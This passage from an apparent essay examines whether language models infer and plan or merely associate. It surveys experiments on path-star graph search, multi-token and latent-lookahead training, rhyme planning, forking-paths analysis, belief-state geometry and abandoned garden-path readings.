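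These checks show that the steps in these results follow logically, which rules out half of conclusion A, that the text only resembles an argument. The other half, that the model has not derived what it writes, is harder to settle, because a proof doesn't show how anyone found it.

If a model proposes steps by association, a checker that throws out the bad ones can't fully explain how it finds a proof, because a step can pass the checker and still lead nowhere, as 3 × 8 = 24 does. Suppose a proof needs 30 choices, each with ten valid options and only one useful one. Choosing at random would succeed once in $10^{30}$ attempts. Real proofs can take many routes, but three hours of computing still would not make up for such odds. The model has to be good at proposing useful steps, and it may do this by recognising that a problem resembles others where a technique worked. Leech and colleagues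 report that the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

There is little evidence about how the models reached their results. OpenAI released summaries of its model's attempts for only ten results, and told Scientific American that a single prompt to a single agent produced nearly every paper. Sutherland said outsiders should treat this as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Until then, they also can't test how the model handles reworded versions of the problems. Alpöge worked alongside Claude, so it is hard to separate their contributions, though he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

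The readable versions of the proofs don't fill the gap. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A later result, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, came with a 1,147-page written proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists accepted the result after checking that its Lean code matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

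### Whether association can amount to inference

One objection is that the contrast between word association and inference is false. Each step in the Dallas experiment is itself an association, first of Dallas with Texas and then of Texas and "capital" with Austin. If associations between rich enough internal representations reliably lead to the right conclusion, inference may consist of nothing more.

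The objection is right that no single component of a neural network carries out inference. The network consists of weighted connections, just as a calculator consists of switches. But the way the connections are arranged affects how many the network needs. Suppose that for each of 1,000 US cities, a network must give five facts about the city's state, such as its capital and governor. If it links each city directly to each fact, it needs 5,000 links. If it links each city to its state and each of the 50 states to its facts, it needs 1,250 links, 1,000 from cities to states and 250 from states to facts. A sixth fact would add 1,000 links to the first design but only 50 to the second.

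The two networks also respond differently when a fact changes. Suppose a prompt says that Texas has moved its capital to Houston. The second network can change one link, which updates the answer for Dallas, El Paso and every other Texan city. The first network has a separate link for each city, so changing the one for Dallas leaves El Paso with Austin. Both networks work by association, but only the second gives answers that follow from the new fact, and the second test would tell them apart.

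The difference between word association and inference is therefore one of degree, and depends on how wide a range of changes a model's answers follow correctly. The Dallas circuit, which handles American states more easily than other places, falls somewhere in the middle. This weakens premise 2, because showing that a network works by association doesn't show that it can't infer. The premise requires the associations to be between words, as in Shanahan's example of the first person on the Moon, but the circuit reaches its answer through Texas, a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. Still, the objection doesn't establish that rich representations are enough. GPT-4 had them too, and it decoded likely sentences about four times as often as unlikely ones.

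## Choosing a step for the sake of a later one

The circuit that led from Dallas to Austin worked forwards, and each step used only what the network already had. The first step of the 3, 3, 8, 8 puzzle is different, because the only reason to choose 8 ÷ 3 is the later steps it makes possible.

This makes lookahead the hard case for next-token prediction. When a solution to the puzzle appears in a training text, a model can predict most of its tokens from the ones just before, since "8/3" follows "8 ÷ 3 =" whatever the goal is. Only a few tokens depend on how the solution ends, and the training penalty is averaged over all tokens, so those few get no extra weight. A model could therefore predict such texts quite well and still be unable to start a solution.

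### A graph with one real choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, called path-star, has only one such token. It uses a graph, which is a set of numbered nodes joined by arrows, or edges. Several arms of equal length leave one node, and the model must write out the arm that ends at a given goal. Here is a small graph with three arms:

- 5 → 12 → 40 → 7
- 5 → 31 → 8 → 66
- 5 → 90 → 23 → 14

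The model gets the nine edges in random order, for example 8→66, 5→90, 12→40, 5→31, 23→14, 40→7, 31→8, 90→23, 5→12. It then gets the start, 5, and the goal, 66. The correct answer is 5, 31, 8, 66. Each graph has new random numbers, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

The easy method is to work backward from the goal. The only edge into 66 comes from 8, and the only edge into 8 comes from 31, which is next to the start. Reversing this path gives the answer without any guessing.

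Teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct earlier tokens while it predicts each one, offers an even easier way to get most of the answer right:

| Node to predict | Correct answer so far | Edges leaving the last node |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 5 | 5→12, 5→31, 5→90 |
| 8 | 5, 31 | 31→8 |
| 66 | 5, 31, 8 | 8→66 |

To predict 8 and 66, the network only has to find the edge that leaves the previous node and copy the node at the other end, so it can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned this shortcut, it gets almost no penalty on the later nodes and learns nothing more from them. It can then learn to use the goal only from the first node after the start.

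One token gives very little guidance here, because the backward method is a chain of lookups and the prediction is right only if every lookup is right. If the chain has four lookups and training must find each one among ten possible operations, there are 10,000 combinations, and a network with three correct lookups predicts the first node no better than a network with none. Training relies on small improvements that lower the penalty, and here no small improvement does. Bachmann and Nagarajan list exceptions to this argument, including very short arms and networks that have already learned from similar problems with the steps written out.

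In their experiments, they trained each network on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. These are the percentages of correct paths for GPT-2 large, a pretrained model from 2019, when each path had five nodes:

| Arms | Picking an arm at random | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Earlier answer tokens hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
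| 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With $d$ arms, ordinary training gives an accuracy of about $1/d$, the same as guessing. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, a network with a different design, did no better. With 20 arms, both failed even when they wrote the path backwards.

Further tests support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan put the first node of a randomly chosen arm into the answer, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except, again, on the graphs with 20 arms. When they supplied the correct first node, the small transformer wrote paths of up to 40 nodes almost without error. The whole error therefore happens at the first choice, rather than accumulating from small errors over a long answer as in LeCun's formula.

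They also trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first node, so there were no later nodes to use the shortcut on. It still did no better than guessing. The first node is therefore hard to learn by itself, even without the shortcut, and the shortcut removes the help that the later nodes could have given.

The backward version uses the same network, teacher forcing and token-by-token loop, and differs only in the order of the nodes. In the order 66, 8, 31, 5, each node takes one lookup, so a model could write the path backwards as a chain of thought and then copy it out forwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan recommend this kind of solution where it is available, but they doubt that it suits tasks such as fiction, where it is unclear what the intermediate steps should be. They suspect, but did not test, that a model trained on novels would learn to explain a plot twist after it has happened but never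 learn to prepare one.

### Easier versions of the same search

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, shows that networks can learn path-star with ordinary next-token training after small changes to the task. The failure itself was easy to reproduce. Small eight-layer transformers did not learn the unchanged task even on graphs with nine nodes, although each network trained on 100 million examples. Several changes helped:

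- Frydenlund hid or replaced some of the earlier answer tokens during training. With 31 hidden, the network can't find 8 by looking up the edge that leaves 31, so it has to go back one step from 66.
- The goal could be any node on the arm instead of always the last one. If the goal is 8, one step back is enough to find 31.
- The arms varied in length from graph to graph.
- The network trained on trees with side branches and was then tested on ordinary stars.

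All of these changes add easier versions of the backward search to the training data. A network can learn to go back one step, then two, and so on, and each improvement lowers the penalty. Varying the goal or the length leaves the Clever Hans shortcut available, but the networks still learned to choose the right arm. Networks can therefore learn lookahead despite the shortcut, if they can also learn it gradually during training.

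The successes were limited to small graphs. Frydenlund tried two to five arms with 5 to 15 nodes each, and every method broke down as the arms became longer or more numerous. The supply of training data also mattered. Most of these networks trained on newly generated graphs throughout. When Frydenlund returned to a fixed set of graphs and restored other details of the original experiment, varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 trials.

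In one unsuccessful attempt, the network had to write a list matching the first node of each arm with the last before giving its answer. For the graph above, the list would pair 12 with 7, 31 with 66, and 90 with 14. The networks learned the task in only 4 of 80 trials. They could identify the first and last nodes, and even sort them, but couldn't work out which belonged together. Matching them requires following the edges but doesn't involve choosing between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing an arm and has little to do with planning.

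This is a good reason to stop calling path-star a pure test of planning, but the failure still matters. Lookahead also takes several unwritten steps, so if models have trouble learning any chain of such steps in training, they will have trouble learning lookahead too. The same difficulty may be why GPT-4o could not simplify Xiang and colleagues' expression when it had to answer immediately.

### Training on more than the next token

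Another remedy is to change what the network has to predict. In multi-token prediction, extra outputs use the same hidden state to predict the token after next and sometimes several more. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses these outputs only in training, so its models still generate one token at a time. On graphs with two arms and five-node paths, a model trained to predict two tokens reached 100 per cent accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while a model trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50 per cent however many examples it had.

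A small graph shows how one extra token can help. It has two arms, 3 → 6 → 0 and 3 → 7 → 2. The input lists the edges as 3 7, 6 0, 7 2, 3 6, followed by the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The model should continue with 6 and then 0.

At the final 3, the extra output has to predict the token after next, which is 0. This is also the goal, which comes immediately before the final 3, so the first layer can solve this by copying the previous token. It learns to do so at every position, so at the 0 in the edge "6 0" it stores a 6. The second layer can then work backwards from the goal by finding the matching 0 in the list of edges and reading off the stored 6, the node before the goal.

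With next-token training alone, the first layer can learn only through the second, which starts out giving every position equal weight. The correct next token, 6, appears somewhere in the list of edges but never immediately before the final 3. Training therefore pushes the first layer away from copying the previous token, which the backward search needs it to do.

Huang and colleagues prove this for a simplified two-layer network and three-node paths. The proof relies on the goal coming right before the start in the input, so it doesn't directly explain their result for longer paths. But they found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five arms.

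They also tested binary trees, where the shortcut fails because the path branches at every step, so looking up the edges that leave the last node always gives two candidates. Models trained on next-token prediction began to learn this task, and they improved with more data and larger networks. Multi-token prediction was still better in most comparisons, especially when data or network size was limited. The complete failure on path-star thus depends on an unusual feature of that task, which is that only one token of the answer requires knowing the goal. When many tokens require it, ordinary training can teach some lookahead, though less efficiently.

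The benefit of predicting more tokens also varies between tasks. Huang and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a version of the game of 24 with other target numbers, and on 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each met if at least one of three statements is true. The solver must choose which statements are true so that every condition is met. An early choice can make a much later condition impossible to meet.

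| Tokens predicted in training | Countdown, % correct | 3-SAT, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The change in training turns a model that usually fails on 3-SAT into one that usually succeeds, but it raises accuracy on Countdown by less than five percentage points.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found a larger gain on their own set of Countdown problems, from 33.1 per cent with next-token training to 57.3 per cent with a prediction horizon of eight tokens. They also checked each equation the models wrote. Most of the false ones, such as "24 − 5 = 24", came last, apparently because a poor choice at an earlier step had left no true equation that would reach the target, as in the failed attempt at 3, 3, 8, 8.

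Teoh and colleagues add a different training target, in which a small extra network predicts the model's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token. This encourages each hidden state to contain information that later ones will need. The method solved close to 100 per cent of path-star problems in the original setting with 200,000 training graphs, even with seven arms and seven-node paths. Multi-token prediction failed on some of the graph sizes they tried, so Huang and colleagues' perfect score on two arms doesn't always carry over to larger graphs.

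The advantage almost disappears in general language models. Teoh and colleagues pretrained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and compared their average scores on eight standard tests. Next-token training scored 58.82 per cent, the two versions of multi-token prediction scored 58.73 and 58.69, and their method scored 59.21 at best. Most of these tests consist of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations or school science. These questions require little lookahead, so the tests poorly measure whether the extra targets improve lookahead.

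A related weakness appears when the model has to use a graph it learned in training instead of one given in the prompt. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) cite earlier experiments in which next-token models scored over 90 per cent on routes that were in the training data or needed one additional link, but only about 60 per cent on routes that needed two. According to their analysis, next-token training teaches a model which destinations it has seen reached from each node, and predicting two tokens lets it combine these facts. If the training texts include routes from A to B and from B to C, for example, the model can learn that C is reachable from A without having seen a route between them. Predicting two tokens can also teach the model links that don't exist, although they report that the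 benefit outweighs this.

Multi-token prediction is already in use outside the laboratory. Huang and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 as one of the models trained with it, and DeepSeek built R1-Zero on the pretrained version of V3. Calling R1-Zero a "next-token predictor" therefore accurately describes how it writes but leaves out part of how it was trained.

### Looking ahead in the hidden states

Multi-token prediction gives the model no extra computation when it generates text. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that does, called latent lookahead. The paper illustrates the need for it with a small Sudoku in which the first empty cell could hold 1 or 3. Another empty cell can only hold 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills in the cells in order has to work out the later cell before it writes the first.

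At a chosen point, the model stops producing tokens and feeds its last hidden state back into the network as if it were the next token. It repeats this a fixed number of times. During training, the first of these extra states must predict the next token of the correct answer, the second the token after that, and so on. The extra states can attend to one another in both directions, so a result about a later cell can change the prediction for an earlier one. The model then writes a token from the first extra state.

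Noci and colleagues trained two-layer networks from scratch on four tasks. In ProsQA, the model must decide which of two nodes in a graph can be reached from a given starting node.

| Training method | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
| Same, with filler tokens before the answer | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |

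The filler tokens give the network about as many extra positions without requiring it to predict the future there, so extra positions alone don't explain the gain. Extra depth doesn't explain it either, since an ordinary network with 32 layers solved only 80 per cent of the small Sudokus. The improvement on mazes is too small to mean much, at six more correct answers on 200 test mazes.

The model also did worse when it generated all its tokens at once from the extra states than when it looked ahead and generated only the next one. So on this task, generating one token at a time did no harm once the model could compute more before each token.

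Whether the method helps models that are already pretrained is less clear. Noci and colleagues added it to two small pretrained models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Results on mathematics and logic problems were mixed, and overall about as good as with ordinary training. The models seemed to have difficulty learning to look ahead at that stage. Training with the method is also slow, because the network has to compute the extra states one after another.

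### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

These experiments leave open whether a large language model looks ahead without such special training. Good writing alone can't settle the question, because even a neat rhyme doesn't require lookahead. In verse, the words that follow a line ending in "true" often lead naturally to "you", so a model could pick each word to suit the words before it and still end on the rhyme.

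Lindsey and colleagues examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the method they had used for Dallas and Austin. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for "habit", another possible rhyme, were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

When they then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in features for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", although this doesn't rhyme. The earlier words of the line also changed to lead up to the new ending. This is lookahead in Bachmann and Nagarajan's sense, since the network had a later word in its hidden states and used it to choose the words before it. But Haiku had been trained further after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show which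 stage of training produced this ability.

Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), studied how such planning depends on model size, using Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their tests requires planning only one word ahead. A model that is about to write "accountant" should first write "an", not "a". They found features for the coming word that caused the model to write "an", and this ability increased with size. The results were weaker for rhyming couplets, where models often picked out a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom shaped the line far ahead to suit it. All of these models are small compared with the leading ones of 2026.

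Next-token training can teach this kind of foresight because later positions use the hidden states of earlier ones. When training lowers the penalty for "rabbit", it can also change what the network computes at the line break, if that helps predict the word. This can't happen in path-star, because the shortcut already predicts the later nodes perfectly and leaves no penalty on them to reduce.

Ordinary text may also provide the gradual practice that the path-star task lacks. Choosing between "a" and "an" requires looking one word ahead, opening a bracket or a quotation requires looking a little further, and writing the first line of a proof may require looking much further. This range resembles the mixture of easy and hard searches that helped Frydenlund's networks. Such practice could plausibly explain why planning appears in language models, but none of these experiments tests that explanation.

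### From small graphs to large models

Path-star is a counterexample to the assumption that a network will learn any prediction it can represent, given enough examples. GPT-2 large could learn the whole backward search on the smaller graphs, but ordinary training didn't teach it. This is a clear example for critics who say that next-token training can reward a model for the easy parts of an argument and leave the decisive part unlearned.

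The example doesn't show that large models lack lookahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say they don't know whether the failure extends to everyday text generation. Frydenlund warns against drawing conclusions about other kinds of search from graph search, because the nodes are meaningless numbers and small details of the set-up determine whether a network learns. The rhyme experiment is direct evidence that at least one large model can choose a word for the sake of a later one.

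Planning a rhyme is easier than solving the 24 puzzle. The model needs to keep one or two candidate words available, and the sound of the previous line suggests them. The puzzle has no similar cue for starting with 8 ÷ 3, and none of these experiments found a language model working out such a first step in its hidden states.

A model may not need to plan ahead if it can try the options in writing. On the path-star task, a network that knows only the shortcut can write out one arm, compare its last node with the goal, and move on to another arm if they don't match. With five arms, it would need three attempts on average. Bachmann and Nagarajan's view that checking and backtracking can't rescue a network that has failed to learn a plan is therefore too pessimistic for this task. But the number of attempts rises quickly when a problem has several choices in a row. Ten choices between two options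 give 1,024 possible paths, and a model without any lookahead would have to try about half of them on average.

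## What the model keeps of the words it did not choose

A model that tries options in writing needs another option when the first one fails. For example, it might start the 3, 3, 8, 8 puzzle with 3 × 8, although it also gave some probability to 8 ÷ 3. According to the second half of premise 4, no trace of 8 ÷ 3 remains, so the model has nothing to go back to if 3 × 8 fails.

### Where an unchosen step could survive

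The network's output probabilities cover every option for the next word, but the program feeds back only the word it draws, as Aina and Linzen (2021) describe in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*. If the program draws "3", the next input is the same whether "8" had a probability of 0.1 or 0.4.

Good options do get lost this way. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows three school word problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, went wrong at a single token. In one, it wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left the birthday host out of the count. The word "invited" instead of the comma leads to the right answer, and it was already the model's second or third choice. It became the first choice when the researchers made the model favor generally common words less. They offer the three cases only as illustrations.

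Hidden states last longer, since those from every layer but the top one remain available to later positions. The model computes its final scores from the top layer, so later positions can't access the exact probabilities, but they can access most of what the network used to compute them.

An unchosen step appears in the text only if the model writes it down, as in "or else start with 8 ÷ 3". But the question stays in the text, so after 3 × 8 fails, the model can attend to 3, 3, 8, 8 again and work out the possible first steps from scratch. Returning to 8 ÷ 3 therefore doesn't show that the model had stored it.

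### Changing one token and writing on

Most unchosen tokens would have made no difference. To find the ones that matter, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a procedure they call forking-paths analysis:

- The model writes one complete answer, the base path.
- At each position, the researchers list the tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5 per cent, up to a maximum of ten.
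- They put each of these tokens in turn at that position, keep the text before it, and let the model write on to the end 30 times.
- A second model reads the final answer out of every continuation.

The result is an outcome distribution, the probabilities of the possible final answers from a given point. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution after token $w$ at position $t$, the distribution just before the choice is the average over all the options:

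$$o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\;o_{t,w}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the question and the answer so far. The puzzle illustrates this with invented probabilities, treating each first step as if it were one token.

| First step | Probability of the step | Success after it | Contribution to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 | 0.7 | 10% | 7% |
| 8 ÷ 3 | 0.1 | 80% | 8% |
| anything else | 0.2 | 20% | 4% |

Before the choice, the model has a 19 per cent chance of solving the puzzle. The chance falls to 10 per cent if it writes 3 × 8 and rises to 80 per cent if it writes 8 ÷ 3. Since only 8 ÷ 3 can lead to 24, the successes in the other two rows come from attempts in which the model abandons that step and starts again. The model chooses 8 ÷ 3 one time in ten, and those attempts account for more than two-fifths of all successes.

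Real answers contain forks of this kind. Bigelow and colleagues analysed GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 questions for each, and used a statistical test to find abrupt shifts in the outcome distribution. They found at least one shift in 63 per cent of answers on a task that requires giving the last letters of four names, 43 per cent on a broad knowledge test, 27 per cent on school mathematics, and none on a simple task about coin flips. The samples are small because the method uses about a million tokens for each answer analysed.

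In one question the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. Mia Sara then became by far the most likely answer. If the model had written "Robin" instead, the outcomes would have been completely different. Some forks came at places that seemed unimportant. In a problem about electricity use, the likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

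A token's probability is a poor guide to whether it matters. A model may be almost equally likely to write "3 × 8" or "8 × 3", but the choice doesn't affect the answer. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) instead interrupts a chain of thought at line breaks, adds "So the final answer is", and records how the model's probabilities for the answer have changed since the previous break. In a long chain by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, ten forks placed by this signal captured 3.6 times as much change in the chance of success as ten placed where the wording was uncertain. Six of the forks placed by uncertainty fell in a stretch where the outcome was already settled. Low confidence can still be informative, though. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), 83 per cent of the forking points that the method chose on the 2024 AIME came during or right after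 a key step.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have an intention before they speak, while a model may decide what to say as it produces each token. A person who says "Billy woke up in a hole" when they meant "hotel" would correct the slip, but a model might go on to tell a story about a hole. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhyme words in advance, so models don't decide everything they write this way. Resampling can't show that they decide anything this way, because it tests only the text. The hidden states might have represented both actresses until one was sampled.

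### Reading open outcomes from the hidden states

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the alternatives inside the network. They tested whether the hidden states of reasoning models could be used to control and predict the models' uncertainty during chain-of-thought reasoning.

In one test, Zur and colleagues used steering, which means changing a model's hidden states to push it towards a different answer. They found a clear correlation between how uncertain the model was at a token and how easily they could steer it there. They infer that steering works best while alternative paths are available and the model has not yet committed to an answer.

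The correlation is weak evidence that the model represents those paths. The same push changes a probability near 50 per cent more than one near 100 per cent, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. For example, lowering the log-odds of an answer by 2 reduces its probability from 50 to 12 per cent, but only from 99 to 93 per cent. So steering should work better where the answer is still open, even in a model that stored nothing about its options.

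Zur and colleagues also found that they could predict the outcome distribution from the model's hidden states, and they conclude that models implicitly represent the space of possible paths. Successful prediction alone doesn't establish that, because the text so far already contains clues to how it will end, which any competent reader could use. To show that the hidden states contain more than these clues, predictions from them have to be more accurate than those an outside reader could make from the same text.

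*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* offers some evidence of this. It compares several ways of predicting where the chance of success changes, including having a language model judge the steps. In all eight combinations of model and test, the best predictor was a signal that tracks changes in the model's own expected answer. Two of the three versions of that signal come from hidden states.

A more basic limit is that an outcome distribution doesn't list the model's options. Before the first step of the puzzle, researchers might recover the 19 per cent chance of success from a state that represents "this will probably fail" and contains nothing about 8 ÷ 3. After the model has written 3 × 8, they are predicting the distribution from that point on, which has a 10 per cent chance of success. So despite the title of the paper by Zur and colleagues, the prediction concerns the paths still open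 to the model and doesn't test whether it keeps anything about those it didn't take.

### Why prediction favours keeping several hypotheses

There is a theoretical reason to expect a good predictor to represent more than one possibility. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a process that produces text while passing through states the reader can't see. To predict the text as well as possible, the reader needs a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the text so far.

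In one of their examples, a program writes 0, then 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1, and repeats. Someone who starts reading partway through sees "1, 0". There are two explanations:

- The 1 was the fixed one and the 0 was random, so the next digit is 0.
- The 1 was random and the 0 was the fixed one, so the next digit is 1.

Both are equally likely, so the best forecast for the next digit is fifty-fifty. Someone who sees "0, 1" instead knows exactly where the program is, because a random 0 could not have come before a 1. The next digit is the random one, so the best forecast is again fifty-fifty. The two readers agree about the next digit but not about the one after it, which must be 0 after "0, 1" but has a 75 per cent chance of being 1 after "1, 0".

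Each new token changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The row $\eta$ holds the probabilities of the hidden states before token $x$. The table $T^{(x)}$ gives, for each pair of states, the probability of writing $x$ while moving from one to the other. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A transformer could leave out the difference between the two readers' beliefs and compute it from the digits one position later, so only an experiment can show whether the model keeps the difference. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and recovered the belief states from the hidden states with linear regression. The strongest evidence came from a process that writes two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two are equal. In this process, many belief states lead to the same next-token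 forecast. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between belief states ($R^2=0.95$), and followed distances between next-token forecasts much less closely ($R^2=0.31$). So training on the next token had produced representations of information that matters only for later tokens. This information was spread over several layers and partly missing from the last one, but later positions can still use it because they can read the lower layers.

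Large language models do something similar with processes they have never seen. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. They read the belief states from the hidden states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When they altered the part of the hidden state they had identified, the models predicted about as well as before if it held a suitable belief, but much worse if it held an unrelated one. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) also reports belief states in a model trained on more realistic text, though they were noisier than an ideal reader's.

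The models' predictions didn't use all the information in their hidden states. For most combinations of model and process, Balcells and colleagues could make more accurate predictions from the hidden states than the model itself made. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically only as accurate as those of a simple rule based on the last three to five letters.

Belief states are also hypotheses about where a text comes from, and an ideal reader drops each hypothesis once the text rules it out. After "0, 1", the possibility that the 0 was random has zero probability and no longer matters for prediction. The theory therefore explains why a model would represent both 3 × 8 and 8 ÷ 3 before it chooses, but gives no reason to expect it to retain 8 ÷ 3 after choosing 3 × 8.

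### Readings that the sentence has ruled out

Whatever an ideal reader would do, a transformer can't erase its earlier hidden states. Researchers can use garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to an interpretation that later words rule out, to test whether the old interpretation still affects the model.

While such a sentence is still ambiguous, a model can give weight to both readings. Aina and Linzen had GPT-2 complete each sentence beginning 100 times. It sometimes continued "The scientist proved the theory" with "through two experiments", where the theory is what the scientist proved, and sometimes with "was correct", where the theory starts a new clause. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found features for both readings active at once inside two small models, though most of these features supported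 the same reading. But the models did not reuse those features to answer questions about the sentence.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, asked what happens to later text when the first reading of a sentence turns out to be wrong. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted, until "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. By then the network has computed the hidden states at "the deer" under the wrong reading, and they don't change.

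After this sentence, Ding gave the models a new one beginning "While the nurse washed" and measured how strongly they preferred "washed the baby", where the baby is the object, to "washed, the baby". The abandoned reading of the first sentence strengthened this preference. Averaged over 22 models, the effect was 76 per cent as large as after a sentence in which the deer really is the object. Comparisons with other sentences ruled out the missing comma and the choice of verb as the main causes.

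To find the source of the effect, Ding replaced the hidden states at "the deer" with states from a version that has a comma after "hunted", which prevents the misreading. This left an average of 37 per cent of the effect in nine models, and almost none in the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" left the whole effect. The models were therefore using the abandoned interpretation from the earlier positions, even though later positions contained the correct one.

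Explicit corrections don't remove old information either. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and had them complete "To confirm, the meeting is on". In eight of the nine, the withdrawn statement made the odds of "Thursday" relative to "Monday" roughly 2 to 10 times higher than they were after a text in which a dinner, rather than the meeting, was on Thursday.

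These experiments contradict the claim that a transformer discards everything it considered at each step. They also count against the weaker claim that it never uses what remains. But an abandoned reading differs from an unchosen step because the words it interprets are still in the text, whereas 8 ÷ 3 was never written. What remained was also unhelpful, because it biased later text towards an interpretation that the sentence had already ruled out.

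### What models can recall and report

A model that could deliberately consult its earlier states might extract more information from them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Claude models, comes closest to testing this. The researchers showed a model an unrelated sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced its answer to be a random word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say "bread", it usually said the word was an accident. But if they added a representation of "bread" to its hidden states at positions before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and even made up a reason for it. Adding the same representation after the answer did not have this effect.

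So the model used hidden states from before its output to judge what it had meant to say. A model would need that kind of access to recall that 8 ÷ 3 had been a candidate. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, but the ability was unreliable even in those two. In another test, the researchers added a concept to the hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Under the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials.

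Models do worse when they have to say what would have changed their answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne describes tests of seven models on tables of data such as patients' ages and blood pressures. If a model predicted a high risk of heart disease for a man with a blood pressure of 135, for example, the researchers asked what change to his data would have led it to predict a low risk. They checked the reply by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation. With no further instruction, the models nearly always named a change that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually named one too small to alter the prediction.

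This question is about other inputs, so a model could fail it and still represent the options it had for the input it received. But such a failure does mean that asking the model which other answers it nearly gave is a poor way to find out whether it represents them.

### Holding an option and going back to it

None of these studies shows a model returning to a step because it had kept that step in its hidden states. A direct test on the puzzle would start after the model has written 3 × 8 and found that it fails. Researchers would leave the text unchanged but replace the hidden states from before the first step with states in which 8 ÷ 3 was not a candidate. If the model then tried 8 ÷ 3 less often, it must have been using what it had kept. If nothing changed, it was probably working out its options again from the four numbers.

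Working out the unchosen options again may be good enough if the model takes account of what has failed. With the invented probabilities, a model that simply started over would choose 3 × 8 again 70 per cent of the time, and its chance of success would still be 19 per cent. If its own text showed that 3 × 8 had failed and the model excluded that step, the other options would share all the probability. The model would then choose 8 ÷ 3 one time in three, and its chance of success would rise to 40 per cent.

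## Ruling out possibilities and reasoning by cases

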